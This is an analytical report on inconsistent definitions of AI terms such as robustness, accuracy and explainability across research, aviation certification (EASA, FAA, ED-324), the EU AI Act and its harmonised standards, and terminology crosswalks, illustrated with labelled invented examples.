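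*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) surveys published definitions and finds that "AI" is the most frequent keyword, but that it appears only in definitions of "explainable AI" and "explainability". Definitions of "explanation" instead contain words such as "justification" and "causality". This vocabulary may predate AI, but keyword counts can't show where a definition came from.

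### A panel from many fields

A panel drawn from several disciplines could test whether definitions vary by discipline. In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel of experts in several rounds, using the results of each round to prepare the next. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) recruited experts from engineering, computer science, medicine, aerospace and defence for *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study*. They asked each expert for the top three challenges in adopting AI and the top three issues of trust. They sorted the 248 concepts in the answers into 33 groups and published definitions of the 22 top-ranked terms.

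However, the panel supplied only the concerns. Doyle and colleagues wrote the definitions themselves from the literature, which they found inconsistent, and they didn't compare the panel's answers by field. They planned to seek consensus in later rounds on how important and feasible each item was, not on what the words mean. The study is good evidence of what worries experts about autonomous systems, but it can't show whether a surgeon and an aerospace engineer mean the same thing by "robustness".

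Because the entry on robustness draws on many sources, it covers performance beyond the training data, natural shifts in the data, altered inputs and corrupted training data, and it gives "model stability" as a synonym. An EASA applicant would have to split this entry across several requirements.

Another entry supports the idea of inherited vocabularies. Doyle and colleagues call an algorithm unfair if it treats any two nearby inputs differently, and fair otherwise. This is essentially the strict global definition of robustness, and no useful classifier can satisfy either. People who worry about unequal treatment of similar applicants and people who worry about camera noise can therefore use the same formula under different names.

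### How a programme or committee settles a term

Mattioli and colleagues are unusually open about how Confiance.ai made one such decision. The programme's engineers arranged trustworthiness as a tree to score each attribute and combine the scores branch by branch. Its four main branches are technology, interaction, ethics and trusted intermediaries (which covers audit and certification). Explainability is relevant to both ethics and interaction, but in a tree it can go under only one of them. The programme therefore "made an arbitrary choice to be consistent with the methodology", and Mattioli and colleagues discuss explainability under interaction.

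Classifying explainability under ethics instead of interaction could change the result of an assessment. The interaction branch has three attributes (usability, explainability and interpretability), and the ethics branch has five (respect for the law, fairness, accountability, care for the environment and privacy). Suppose an assessor averages the attributes in each branch and then averages the four branches. Explainability makes up 1/12 of the total if it is under interaction and 1/24 if it joins the five under ethics. A system that scores 0.2 on explainability and 0.8 on everything else would get 0.75 in the first case and 0.775 in the second. If the pass mark were 0.76, the system would pass only with explainability under ethics.

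The cause here was a working method. This isn't strictly a remit, but like a remit, it fixes a term's meaning for reasons unrelated to the system under test. It did so without requiring a change in anyone's job, discipline or object of study. One case can't show how often this happens, and other bodies may make similar choices without recording them.

A group of European and American experts also published their working rules in the second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The first edition defined 65 terms. For four weeks in October and November 2023, the experts invited outside comments and received 34 contributions. After reviewing these, they amended 24 terms and added 13.

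The experts' remit influenced which comments counted. They gave priority to comments that contributed to an essential understanding of a risk-based approach to AI and to cooperation between the EU and the US, and they removed comments on terms that still lacked a fixed definition in laws or official documents. They could therefore have chosen a less exact definition that both sides already used over a more exact one with no bearing on transatlantic cooperation. This would fit the remit explanation, and it would be defensible because the experts were writing for diplomats and regulators as well as engineers.

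Contributors commented on 41 of the 65 terms, and the experts took the lack of comments on the other 24 as evidence of an emerging consensus. Chance could produce nearly the same result. If each of 34 contributors had commented on two terms picked at random, each term would have had a probability of (63/65)³⁴, or about 35 percent, of drawing no comment. About 22 terms would then have gone without comment, whether or not the contributors agreed on them.

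Real contributors don't pick terms at random. Some may have skipped a term because they were content with it, found it unimportant or ran out of time. The exercise also can't show whether regulators, companies and academics wanted different things, because the experts sorted the comments by term, not by contributor. They published all the contributions, so another researcher could make that comparison.

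The evidence that the same people accept different definitions in different committees is suggestive at best. Guillaume Soudain of EASA reviewed the DEEL white paper, which counts much of what EASA calls stability as robustness, but a reviewer doesn't have to endorse every definition in a paper.

### Whether a measure settles the wording

"Accuracy" is defined in different ways even though machine learning engineers calculate it every day and both versions are easy to measure, so a lack of measures can't be the reason. Doyle and colleagues define it as the number of correct predictions divided by the total. The experts of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council define it as the closeness of estimates to the true values, and they revised that entry for the second edition. A gauge that always reads 4.9 mm for a 5 mm weld is very accurate by the second definition, but its accuracy is zero by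 the first if only exact readings count as correct.

By contrast, the people Bosch and colleagues interviewed largely agreed on a definition of "trustworthy" but disagreed about what would demonstrate it.

Explainability fits the prediction better, since it has neither an agreed definition nor an agreed measure. Eleven of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said their current explanation methods were insufficient for their goals. Interviewees also complained that they had no standard metrics and few human-written explanations to compare results with. But the causation could run the other way, because people who disagree about what an explanation is for will have trouble agreeing on how to score one.

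### Whether the divergence is temporary

The definitions may differ only because the field is young. On this view, researchers try out many definitions, standards bodies select a few, and engineers stop using the rest. Some of the evidence supports this. Confiance.ai adopted the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness instead of inventing one, the EU's automated driving rules took over most of the UN's terminology, and European and American experts agreed on a joint list of terms. The more consistent usage that Dhaini and colleagues found in industry could also be an early sign that the definitions are converging.

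In the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, from July and August 2026, 98 of 128 practitioners (77 percent) agreed that audits should use shared robustness terminology, and 110 (86 percent) agreed that auditors should adapt the assessment to the domain. At least 80 must have agreed with both, so most respondents evidently see no conflict between a common vocabulary and tests that differ between industries.

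The survey questions were about what audits should do, so the answers give little evidence of what the respondents themselves mean by "robustness". About four in five respondents had at most three years' experience assessing robustness, and 57 percent were aged 18 to 24. Owotogbe and colleagues did not compare subgroups, so their results can't show whether auditors and engineers want the same shared terms.

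Older terms give reason to doubt that definitions converge with time. Engineers and lawyers used "safety" long before anyone built neural networks, and the German regulation still contains two notions of it. Mattioli and colleagues note that researchers have studied data quality for decades without agreeing on its characteristics. NIST published its distinction between explainability and interpretability in January 2023, but the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed over the following two years mostly used the words differently.

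Attempts to clarify terms can also add new definitions. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), a literature review and practitioner survey on language models in software engineering, found that researchers rarely define trustworthiness explicitly and that practitioners had trouble separating it from trust. The paper then proposed its own definition, under which trustworthiness is an "intrinsic quality" that justifies a user's trust. This quality is meant to be measurable, but the definition, unlike the ISO/IEC one, doesn't require it to be verifiable.

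None of these studies put the same questions to the same kinds of people several years apart, so the speed and even the direction of change are uncertain. Some differences will probably disappear over time and others will remain. Better tests of explanations, for example, could lead engineers to drop definitions that don't help predict anything useful. But a model and the inspection station around it will still be different objects, and operators and assessors will still have different needs.

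Two mature fields can still define the same term differently. Metrologists and machine learning engineers each settled on a meaning of "precision", and the two meanings still conflict. Each field has textbooks, software and contracts that depend on its own meaning, so changing either meaning would be harder now than at the start.

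## How a definition becomes a certification requirement

The word "robust" affects a product only once someone makes approval, payment or legal compliance depend on it. Engineers first have to turn the word into a requirement, choose a metric and a threshold, run a test and record the evidence. An authority then decides whether the evidence is enough. At each step, someone has to decide something that the word doesn't specify.

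### From the word to the certificate

The runway detector in this table is invented, as are its results.

| Step | Runway detector | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The detector must be robust | Which changes it must withstand |
| Requirement | It finds the runway in fog with visibility of 800 metres or more | Whether fog belongs to the operational design domain |
| Metric | Share of images in which it finds the runway | Whether to count images or whole approaches |
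| Threshold | 95 percent | How many misses the crew can cope with |
| Test | 40 approaches in fog, with 25 images from each | Which airports and which camera |
| Evidence | 960 of 1,000 images correct, with test records | Whether the test data are independent of the training data |
| Certificate | Approval of version 3 with that camera in those conditions | Which later changes need a new assessment |

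The detector found the runway in 96 percent of the images, so it passes. But suppose it missed 40 images, one in each of the 40 approaches. If the requirement had been to "find the runway in 95 percent of approaches", an engineer could have reported 100 percent by counting every approach in which the detector found the runway at least once, or zero by counting only those in which it found the runway in every image. An autopilot that can bridge one missed image would cope with this detector, but one that disconnects at the first gap would disconnect on every approach.

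The later people notice an ambiguous word, the more work it takes to fix. Suppose the applicant took "robust" to mean that small changes in the image don't alter the output, while the authority meant performance in fog. They can fix this in a meeting while the requirement is still a draft, but if they find out when the applicant submits the evidence, somebody has to fly 40 approaches in fog. At an airport with fog on 5 percent of days and four test approaches on each foggy day, that would take about 200 days.

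An ambiguous definition can also cause trouble after approval. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires an analysis of which objectives the applicant must reassess when the hardware or software that runs the model changes, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. An engineer who replaces the processor can work out whether different rounding affects a 95 percent detection rate in fog, but has nothing specific to check if the certification file only describes the detector as robust.

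### EASA starts with objectives

EASA writes general requirements first, then approves products against them. The numbered objectives in its concept papers require applicants, among other things, to define performance metrics, validate the model on independent data that reflect operational conditions, and show that converting the trained model to run on aircraft hardware doesn't degrade its behaviour.

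While binding rules are being prepared, EASA handles early applications through special conditions and certification review items, based on the objectives in the concept papers. It will not initially accept machine learning at assurance levels A or B, and being a small part of a larger system does not lower a model's assurance level. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

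A numbered objective can still be ambiguous. Objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data already available. If engineers test a finished model on 10,000 independent examples it has never seen, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, lets them say with 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the rate in the test.

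Engineers can also calculate a bound from the training data alone, but it has to hold for every model that training could have produced, because training selects the one that fits those data best. A network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With 10,000 training examples, the simplest bound of this kind allows a gap of 105 percentage points between the error rates on training data and new data, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 100. Reducing the bound to five points would take about 4.4 million examples. More refined methods give tighter limits, but an applicant could truthfully call even the 105-point figure a quantified bound. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the usual evidence as a mix of extensive testing and theoretical analysis, so an applicant should agree with EASA beforehand on what the testing and the analysis each have to show.

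### The FAA starts with a product

In the United States, an applicant proposes a particular machine learning function under the existing rules. Where those rules don't fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on how the applicant will show compliance and record it in an issue paper. Broader standards are to follow once the FAA has learned from such cases.

Recommended Cruise Level, Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser, went through this process. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a low-criticality function in which the pilot always makes the decision. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins submitted a white paper covering the network's design, intended use and operational design domain, its training data and procedure, and its test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed how this evidence could satisfy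 the airworthiness requirements. The approved issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Like EASA, the FAA made no allowance for the network being only one component of a larger system.

The adviser was also an easy case because it replaces a conventional algorithm. Engineers can presumably run that algorithm on any inputs to find out what the network should have recommended. For a runway detector, they have only images that people have labelled. The agreement is therefore a better precedent for other networks that approximate a known calculation than for networks that interpret camera images.

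The FAA lists six characteristics for which it expects every applicant to provide requirements and evidence. The requirements in the last column are invented examples for an altitude adviser.

| Characteristic | The FAA's meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | Within 500 feet of the reference altitude in 99 percent of cases |
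| Behaviour | The model's output, "intended" inside the operational design domain and "unintended" outside it | No recommendation above the aircraft's maximum altitude, and none at all outside the domain |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | An average error of at most 200 feet on new flights |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95 percent confidence in the error figure, or a score for each recommendation |
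| Sensitivity | The change in the output when an input changes | A 100 kg change in weight moves the output by at most 100 feet |
| Data completeness | Modelling data cover the domain of valid input values | Data for every range of weight and temperature |

These characteristics specify what to test more precisely than "robust" does, but they still leave decisions open. Suppose the adviser's display rounds to the nearest 1,000 feet. A small change in weight moves the network's output from 35,480 to 35,520 feet, and the display jumps from 35,000 to 36,000. The model meets the sensitivity requirement if "output" means the network's number, but fails if it means the number the pilot sees.

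"Covered" is just as open to interpretation. If engineers divide weight and temperature into ten ranges each, there are 100 combinations. If heavier aircraft always flew in warmer air, the data set could include every range of both inputs but only ten of the combinations. The FAA treats the modelling data as defining the intended behaviour, so nobody would have defined what the adviser should do for a heavy aircraft in cold air.

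### Process and product

The contrast between process and deployed model is less sharp in practice than the FAA suggests when it worries that ED-324/ARP6983 stresses the former over the latter. Data completeness, one of the FAA's six characteristics, concerns the data rather than the finished model. EASA's objectives include tests on independent data, and EASA focuses on the fixed model that runs on the aircraft.

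In its presentation of draft 7, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee describes a development process based on objectives. But it also calls the standard performance-based, reasoning that safety in machine learning means reaching performance thresholds with an accepted level of error. The number of objectives applicants must meet and the records they must keep depend on how a failure would affect safety.

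The way engineers install models supports the FAA's concern. They usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it for a much smaller computer on the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that separate checks of software and hardware items can't show whether the converted model is faithful to the original, so engineers have to assess it after integration. Even perfect training records wouldn't reveal a fault introduced in the conversion. The draft does require evidence that the model keeps its performance when engineers map it onto the real system. The FAA could therefore reasonably ask for results on all six characteristics from the installed version, including those the applicant has already measured on the original.

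### The work that disagreement would duplicate

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, expect that without a common process, applicants would have to certify the same system twice, and that the cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. They give no cost figures, and their employers would benefit from a single process. Duplicate certification is plausible, though, because EASA may want evidence that pilots can understand and use the adviser's explanations, which isn't among the FAA's six characteristics, while the FAA wants a sensitivity figure for the deployed model.

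For now, they advise developing components that satisfy the most stringent requirements from either side. This works if both authorities measure the same thing. A model that reaches 97 percent accuracy satisfies both an authority that requires 95 percent and one that requires 97. But if one authority sets a limit on sensitivity and the other requires a trial of explanations, the two requirements have no common scale. Neither is stricter, so the applicant has to meet both.

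They also recommend that EASA and the FAA accept each other's findings under the existing safety agreement between the EU and the United States, and run joint pilot projects. A joint project would help most with the definitions, because each authority would have to classify the same test result under its own headings. Putting an altitude adviser through both systems would show how much of the evidence counted in both.

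An international committee wrote DO-178C, the standard for conventional software known in Europe as ED-12C, and both authorities accept it through their own guidance as a way to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that ED-324/ARP6983 will serve the same purpose for machine learning. Common standards also have support in the United States, where the research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

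### The aviation standard is late

The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. It goes no higher than level C and leaves out information security and human factors. Applicants are therefore unlikely to learn from it how to produce the explanations that EASA wants for pilots and controllers, even if it helps them with EASA's other requirements.

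SAE's first ballot on the draft ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That count doesn't measure disagreement about definitions, since a comment can only correct punctuation. EUROCAE opened its own 45-day consultation on 1 August 2025. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

The June date has passed, and EUROCAE's list now gives a target of 31 December 2026, which may be only a placeholder for the end of the year. The same list gives 31 December 2020 as the publication date of an earlier report that came out on 30 April 2021, according to the committee's presentation. The committee had also planned to publish worked use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now lists them for June 2027. The first applicants may therefore have the requirements some months before they have official examples of how to apply them.

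EASA had been worried about the standard's timing because it wanted to rely on it in its own rulemaking. For EASA to recognise the standard, the text must still apply to both aircraft and air traffic management, still cover the whole development process, and reflect practice across many uses.

### EASA's proposed rule

EASA has moved ahead with rulemaking before the standard is finished. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains draft specifications on AI trustworthiness for aviation as a whole. A second notice is to apply them to particular fields. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that this notice was due in 2026. EASA told the magazine publisher Halldale that the second notice would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations (*Navigating the Runway*).

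The first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In September 2026, AVweb reported that the second was still to come. EASA's concept paper now also covers advanced automation, so the agency's guidance is broader than its proposed rules.

In a paper for a conference that same month, EASA suggested questions for authorities to put to applicants, including whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the applicant verified that the model meets its intended function "at an appropriate level of performance". EASA attached no number to "appropriate". A general rule could hardly supply one, since an altitude adviser and a runway detector can tolerate very different error rates, so the number has to come from each product's safety assessment.

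EASA also argues that the effort should depend on how much people rely on the system. A maintenance tool may need no qualification if an engineer independently checks every output. If the engineer stops checking, the tool needs qualification at a level that matches the risk, even though the software is the same.

### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in many industries. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends aviation's basic regulation so that future aviation rules take them into account, as EASA's first notice does.

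Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate" level. Their performance on all three must also stay consistent over the whole life cycle. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. The article specifies no thresholds or metrics, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

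Article 15 treats robustness as a property of the whole system, because it allows providers to achieve it through redundancy, including backups. Suppose a model that monitors pressure in a water supply fails on 2 percent of readings, and a simpler backup fails on 5 percent. If the failures are independent, both fail on only 0.1 percent of readings. If they share a sensor, and sensor faults make both fail and account for half of the model's failures, both fail on about 1 percent. A formal proof about the model alone would not reveal this difference, because it depends on whether the model and its backup share a sensor.

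The Act's wording is vague but legally binding. Under the version adopted in 2024, a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to 15 million euros or, for larger companies, 3 percent of worldwide turnover if that is more. A provider therefore has a strong reason to find out beforehand which tests would satisfy an authority.

### How a standard fills in the law

Harmonised standards are meant to supply those tests. The Commission asks a European standards organisation for a standard, and the organisation's experts draft it. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method meets those requirements.

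The presumption of conformity makes a standard's definition of robustness important. The invented weld classifier W passed a test of unchanged output but failed a test of accuracy at a second plant. If a high-risk system had similar results, its provider would get the presumption under a standard based on the first test but not under one based on the second, although Article 15 would be the same.

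The standards are well behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025, they announced a faster procedure for AI standards, which lets them publish a draft after a successful public enquiry without a separate formal vote (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They called the measure exceptional and temporary.

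The EU then postponed the rules, partly because the standards were missing. Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

EN 18286:2026 was the first standard cited in the Official Journal, and the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Luxembourg's standards office had already listed it as published in July, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), but a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. EN 18286 covers quality management, the subject of Article 17, so a provider that follows it completely, including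 its procedures for design, testing and complaints, still has no presumption that its system is robust.

### The missing standard on robustness

No harmonised standard yet turns Article 15 into requirements that can be tested. The public registers suggest that work on accuracy and robustness has restarted as two separate projects. A combined draft on both subjects began in May 2025 as prEN 18229-2, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards institute. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed a draft on transparency under that number. The separate projects on accuracy and robustness began in August 2026, and DIN lists them as the future EN 18229-4 and EN 18229-5 respectively.

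| Requirement in the AI Act | European standard | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286:2026 | Cited in the Official Journal |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | EN 18229-4 | Project began 4 August 2026 |
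| Robustness (Article 15) | EN 18229-5 | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | In development |

In 2025, "prEN 18229-2" referred to a draft standard on accuracy and robustness, but in July 2026 the same number referred to one on transparency. A contract that requires compliance with a draft standard therefore needs to give the draft's date as well as its number.

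*Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a StandICT.eu call for experts, shows that the Commission's request has one item for accuracy and one for robustness, so separating them matches the request. But the drafters will have to decide which part covers accuracy under changed conditions, such as fog. If both do, a provider may have to meet two thresholds for the same test, and if each part leaves fog to the other, nobody has to test for it.

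Little time remains to finish the robustness part. CEN and CENELEC were about to open the public enquiry on EN 18286 in late October 2025, and the Commission cited the standard roughly a year later. At that pace, the robustness part would have to enter its enquiry by about the end of 2026 for providers to have a presumption of conformity when the first high-risk rules apply, and its project began only in August. Experts may be able to reuse the earlier combined draft, but a manufacturer designing a product for 2028 would be unwise to wait for the standard.

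### Who can see the choice being made

If a standard's definition decides who has a presumption of conformity, it matters who writes that definition. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who draft AI standards, and wanted minutes and working documents to be public. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that harmonised standards, which EU judges treat as part of EU law, should be as open as other law.

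In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and assess the final drafts. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on the committee, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But the Commission regards drafting as a private, consensus-based activity and says it has no power to change the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Earlier, when the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission's digital department answered that it held no documents showing them.

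On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Published minutes would be useful to engineers as well as campaigners, because the finished text alone may not show why a committee chose a definition. If the minutes showed that a committee chose a narrow definition of robustness because its members could agree on a test for it, a provider would know that passing the test leaves other risks open. If they showed that the committee had examined those risks and judged them small, the provider would have more reason to rely on the same definition.

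Experts may speak more frankly about failures of their employers' products in a closed meeting, and companies may share test data there that they would otherwise withhold. These arguments for confidentiality apply much less to a list of the experts' employers.

### What auditors do in the meantime

Auditors can't wait for the standards to be finished, so they assemble requirements from what already exists. One certification scheme draws on 38 documents and 95 technical methods. With that many, an auditor is unlikely to overlook a whole subject, but somebody still has to choose among the methods. Suppose five of them bear on robustness and a model passes three. The model will pass the audit 60 percent of the time if the auditor picks one method at random, never if the auditor requires all five, and always if the supplier may choose the method. An audit report should therefore state who chose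 the methods and whether they chose them before seeing any results.

TÜV Austria's auditors narrow the choice by starting from a statistically defined domain and a minimum performance for it. In audits, Schweighofer and colleagues have often found that developers described the domain inadequately, let information from the test data leak into training, neglected biases, or had no controls for drift. Most of these mistakes occur before anyone calculates a score, so a better metric would not have caught them.

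Whether test data has leakage often depends on what "independent" means. A developer may call test images independent because none of the files appears in the training set, while an auditor may mean that they come from different landings. Suppose 800 of 1,000 test images show landings that also supplied training images, and a runway detector is right on 99 percent of those but on only 85 percent of the other 200. It scores 96.2 percent overall and passes a threshold of 95. But an airline will fly only new landings, and the best estimate of the detector's accuracy on those is 85 percent. The auditor can find this only by asking how the developer divided the data, because the score, the threshold and the test records all look correct.

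An audit certificate of this kind has commercial value, and the evidence behind it may help a provider argue that its system complies with Article 15. But the certificate gives no presumption of conformity, since only a cited harmonised standard can do that. A provider that commissions an audit now should keep the raw results for each image and condition as well as the final score. If the European standard on robustness eventually uses a different metric, the provider may be able to calculate the new score from those results instead of repeating the tests.

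## One shared vocabulary or several definitions with stated translations

A company that must design a product before the European standard on robustness exists needs to know what an authority will mean by the word. Standards bodies could write one glossary for everyone. Each organisation could instead keep its own definitions and publish how they relate to those of others. Engineers could also leave words like "robust" out of requirements and specify measurable properties. People have tried all three approaches, at least in part.

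### The case for one glossary

With shared definitions, a supplier could run one set of tests for several customers, and a contract would mean the same thing in Detroit as in Toulouse. The experts of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council expect aligned terms to improve legal certainty and reduce compliance costs. Critics have already called the terminology of the EU's AI Act imprecise and incoherent, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

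The best candidate for a common source is ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which has separate lists of terms for AI, data and machine learning. CEN-CENELEC's *ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2023) records its approval as a European standard on 26 June 2023, which obliges the national standards bodies to adopt it without alteration.

However, ISO and IEC don't use a single vocabulary themselves. In their separate vocabulary of trustworthiness, they kept several definitions of some characteristics for different domains. That document defines robustness by a "level of performance", whereas ISO/IEC 25059 uses "level of functional correctness", as quoted by arc42, a website on software quality. arc42 points out that software engineers typically use "performance" to mean speed. Suppose dust makes a weld checker retake each photograph several times, so that it stays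 97 percent accurate but takes 4 seconds per weld instead of 0.4. The checker is robust if judged by functional correctness, but a software engineer who reads "performance" as speed wouldn't call it robust.

### What the joint lists define

For many terms, the transatlantic experts compared a European and an American definition and then agreed on a final one. Sometimes they chose one of the two. For reliability, they kept the European definition, that a system behaves as expected even for new inputs. The American definition concerned how close first estimates are to later ones.

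The joint definition of robustness combines the American and European definitions. The American half, which NIST also uses, is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. The European half adds robustness "from a social perspective", meaning that the system takes due account of the context in which it operates. A laboratory can test a runway detector against the American half, but the entry includes no method for testing the European half. An American supplier that met the American half might therefore fail the joint definition.

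Combining definitions can also produce an entry that contradicts itself. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's first edition defined accuracy both as the closeness of estimates to true values and, informally, as the fraction of predictions that are right. These two measures can give completely different results, as they did for the gauge that always reads 4.9 mm. The Council removed the fraction definition in the second edition.

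The list also has gaps. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *Joint TTC Roadmap* (2022) gave nine examples of key terms that needed interoperable definitions. The experts defined five of them: trustworthy AI, bias, robustness, safety and security. They set risk and harm aside because legislators were still working on them, and neither edition has an entry for the other two, risk threshold and interpretability. Explainability and confidence, which were not among the nine, have no entries either. The experts never aimed at complete harmonisation because they accept that the EU and US legal systems may need different definitions. The list has still had some use. For example, the *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, cites its definition of accountability.

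In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE published a joint taxonomy (AIR6987/ER-027) in December 2024. In EUROCAE's announcement (2024), SAE's director of standards called "talking the same language" an essential step for the industry. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) only classifies AI techniques and, according to its scope statement, is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. It can help an applicant work out whether a product uses supervised learning, the only kind of learning that the draft ED-324/ARP6983 covers. But two engineers can agree that an altitude adviser is a neural network trained by supervised learning and still disagree about whether it is robust.

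### One definition, two measurements

Even if everyone adopted the same glossary, they would still have to choose how to measure each property. The TAID Working Group cites ISO/IEC 22989 for robustness, and the group's metrics include introducing errors and simulating attacks. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 takes its terms from that standard too, but covers statistical methods.

At the point (1, 1), random changes of up to 0.4 rarely altered the answer of the small classifier from earlier, but an attacker could always alter it. If "good" is the right answer there, the classifier would pass a statistical test with a 95 percent pass mark but fail a simulated attack. Both laboratories could cite the same definition.

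Sharing a source doesn't guarantee the same wording either, as the TAID Working Group's entry on explainability showed.

### Terms that several groups can share

Other glossaries list several definitions without choosing between them. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, a reference page for systems engineers, gives three, with their sources. The definitions concern withstanding external demands without degradation, resisting loss of capability in adverse conditions, and functioning correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Readers can see that the definitions differ, but they can't tell from the page whether a test result under one counts under another.

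The theory of boundary objects supports keeping separate definitions. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied a zoology museum at Berkeley that depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators. These groups had different aims and never agreed on a common view, yet they built an important research collection together. Star and Griesemer attribute this partly to boundary objects, which are things or ideas loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all to recognise.

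One of the museum's boundary objects was the state of California. Collectors' maps emphasised trails and campsites, and biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both showed the same state outline. An operational design domain could work like this in aviation. Pilots would describe it in terms of procedures, data engineers in terms of images and assessors in terms of hazards, as long as they all agreed on whether it included fog.

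The museum relied on standard records as well as loose concepts. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, required collectors to record every animal's habitat and time of capture in the same format. They could do this without knowing any evolutionary theory, and biologists could use the results. Star and Griesemer argue that letting each group go its own way would not have been enough.

The equivalent for a weld checker would be a standard test record that lists each photograph's label and the checker's verdict before and after blurring. One engineer could use it to calculate the share of verdicts that stayed the same, and another to calculate the accuracy after blurring, even if their definitions of robustness conflict.

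*Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to trust. Computer scientists treat trust as a set of measurable properties, sociologists as a way of acting under uncertainty, and philosophers as a relationship that someone can betray. In EU law it is a principle for regulating a market. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues propose treating trust as a "boundary concept" that lets these disciplines work together without agreeing on a definition.

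The comparison with the museum is imperfect because the people there all accepted that California existed, whereas the philosophical part of the paper argues that "reliance" suits AI systems better and that trust should be reserved for the people behind them. Leaving this disagreement unresolved does little legal harm, because, as Tropmann-Frick and colleagues point out, "trustworthiness" appears in the AI Act's binding provisions only in the statement of purpose and in an article on voluntary codes. But robustness is a legal duty under Article 15, so a provider can't leave its meaning open in the same way.

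### Crosswalks between documents

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one document with those of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page links to about a dozen that connect its risk management framework with material from ISO, Singapore, Korea and elsewhere. *Crosswalk 1*, from April 2024, is the most relevant here because it compares the framework's terms with those in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business.

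| Term | NIST framework | Japanese guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Maintaining the level of performance under a variety of circumstances | Maintaining performance under a variety of conditions and avoiding significantly incorrect decisions about unrelated events |
| Accuracy | Closeness of results to true or accepted values | Working satisfactorily for the requirements |
| Resilience | Withstanding unexpected adverse events or changes | No clear mention |
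| Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation | No definition |

The table is useful partly because of its blanks. A Japanese supplier, for example, can see that its national guidelines give no definition of explainability to show an American customer. The table also shows that programmes use the word "accuracy" for different things. An altitude adviser might be required to stay within 500 feet of the best altitude. One that is always 200 feet off and one that is always 400 feet off would both work satisfactorily, but the first would be more accurate by NIST's definition.

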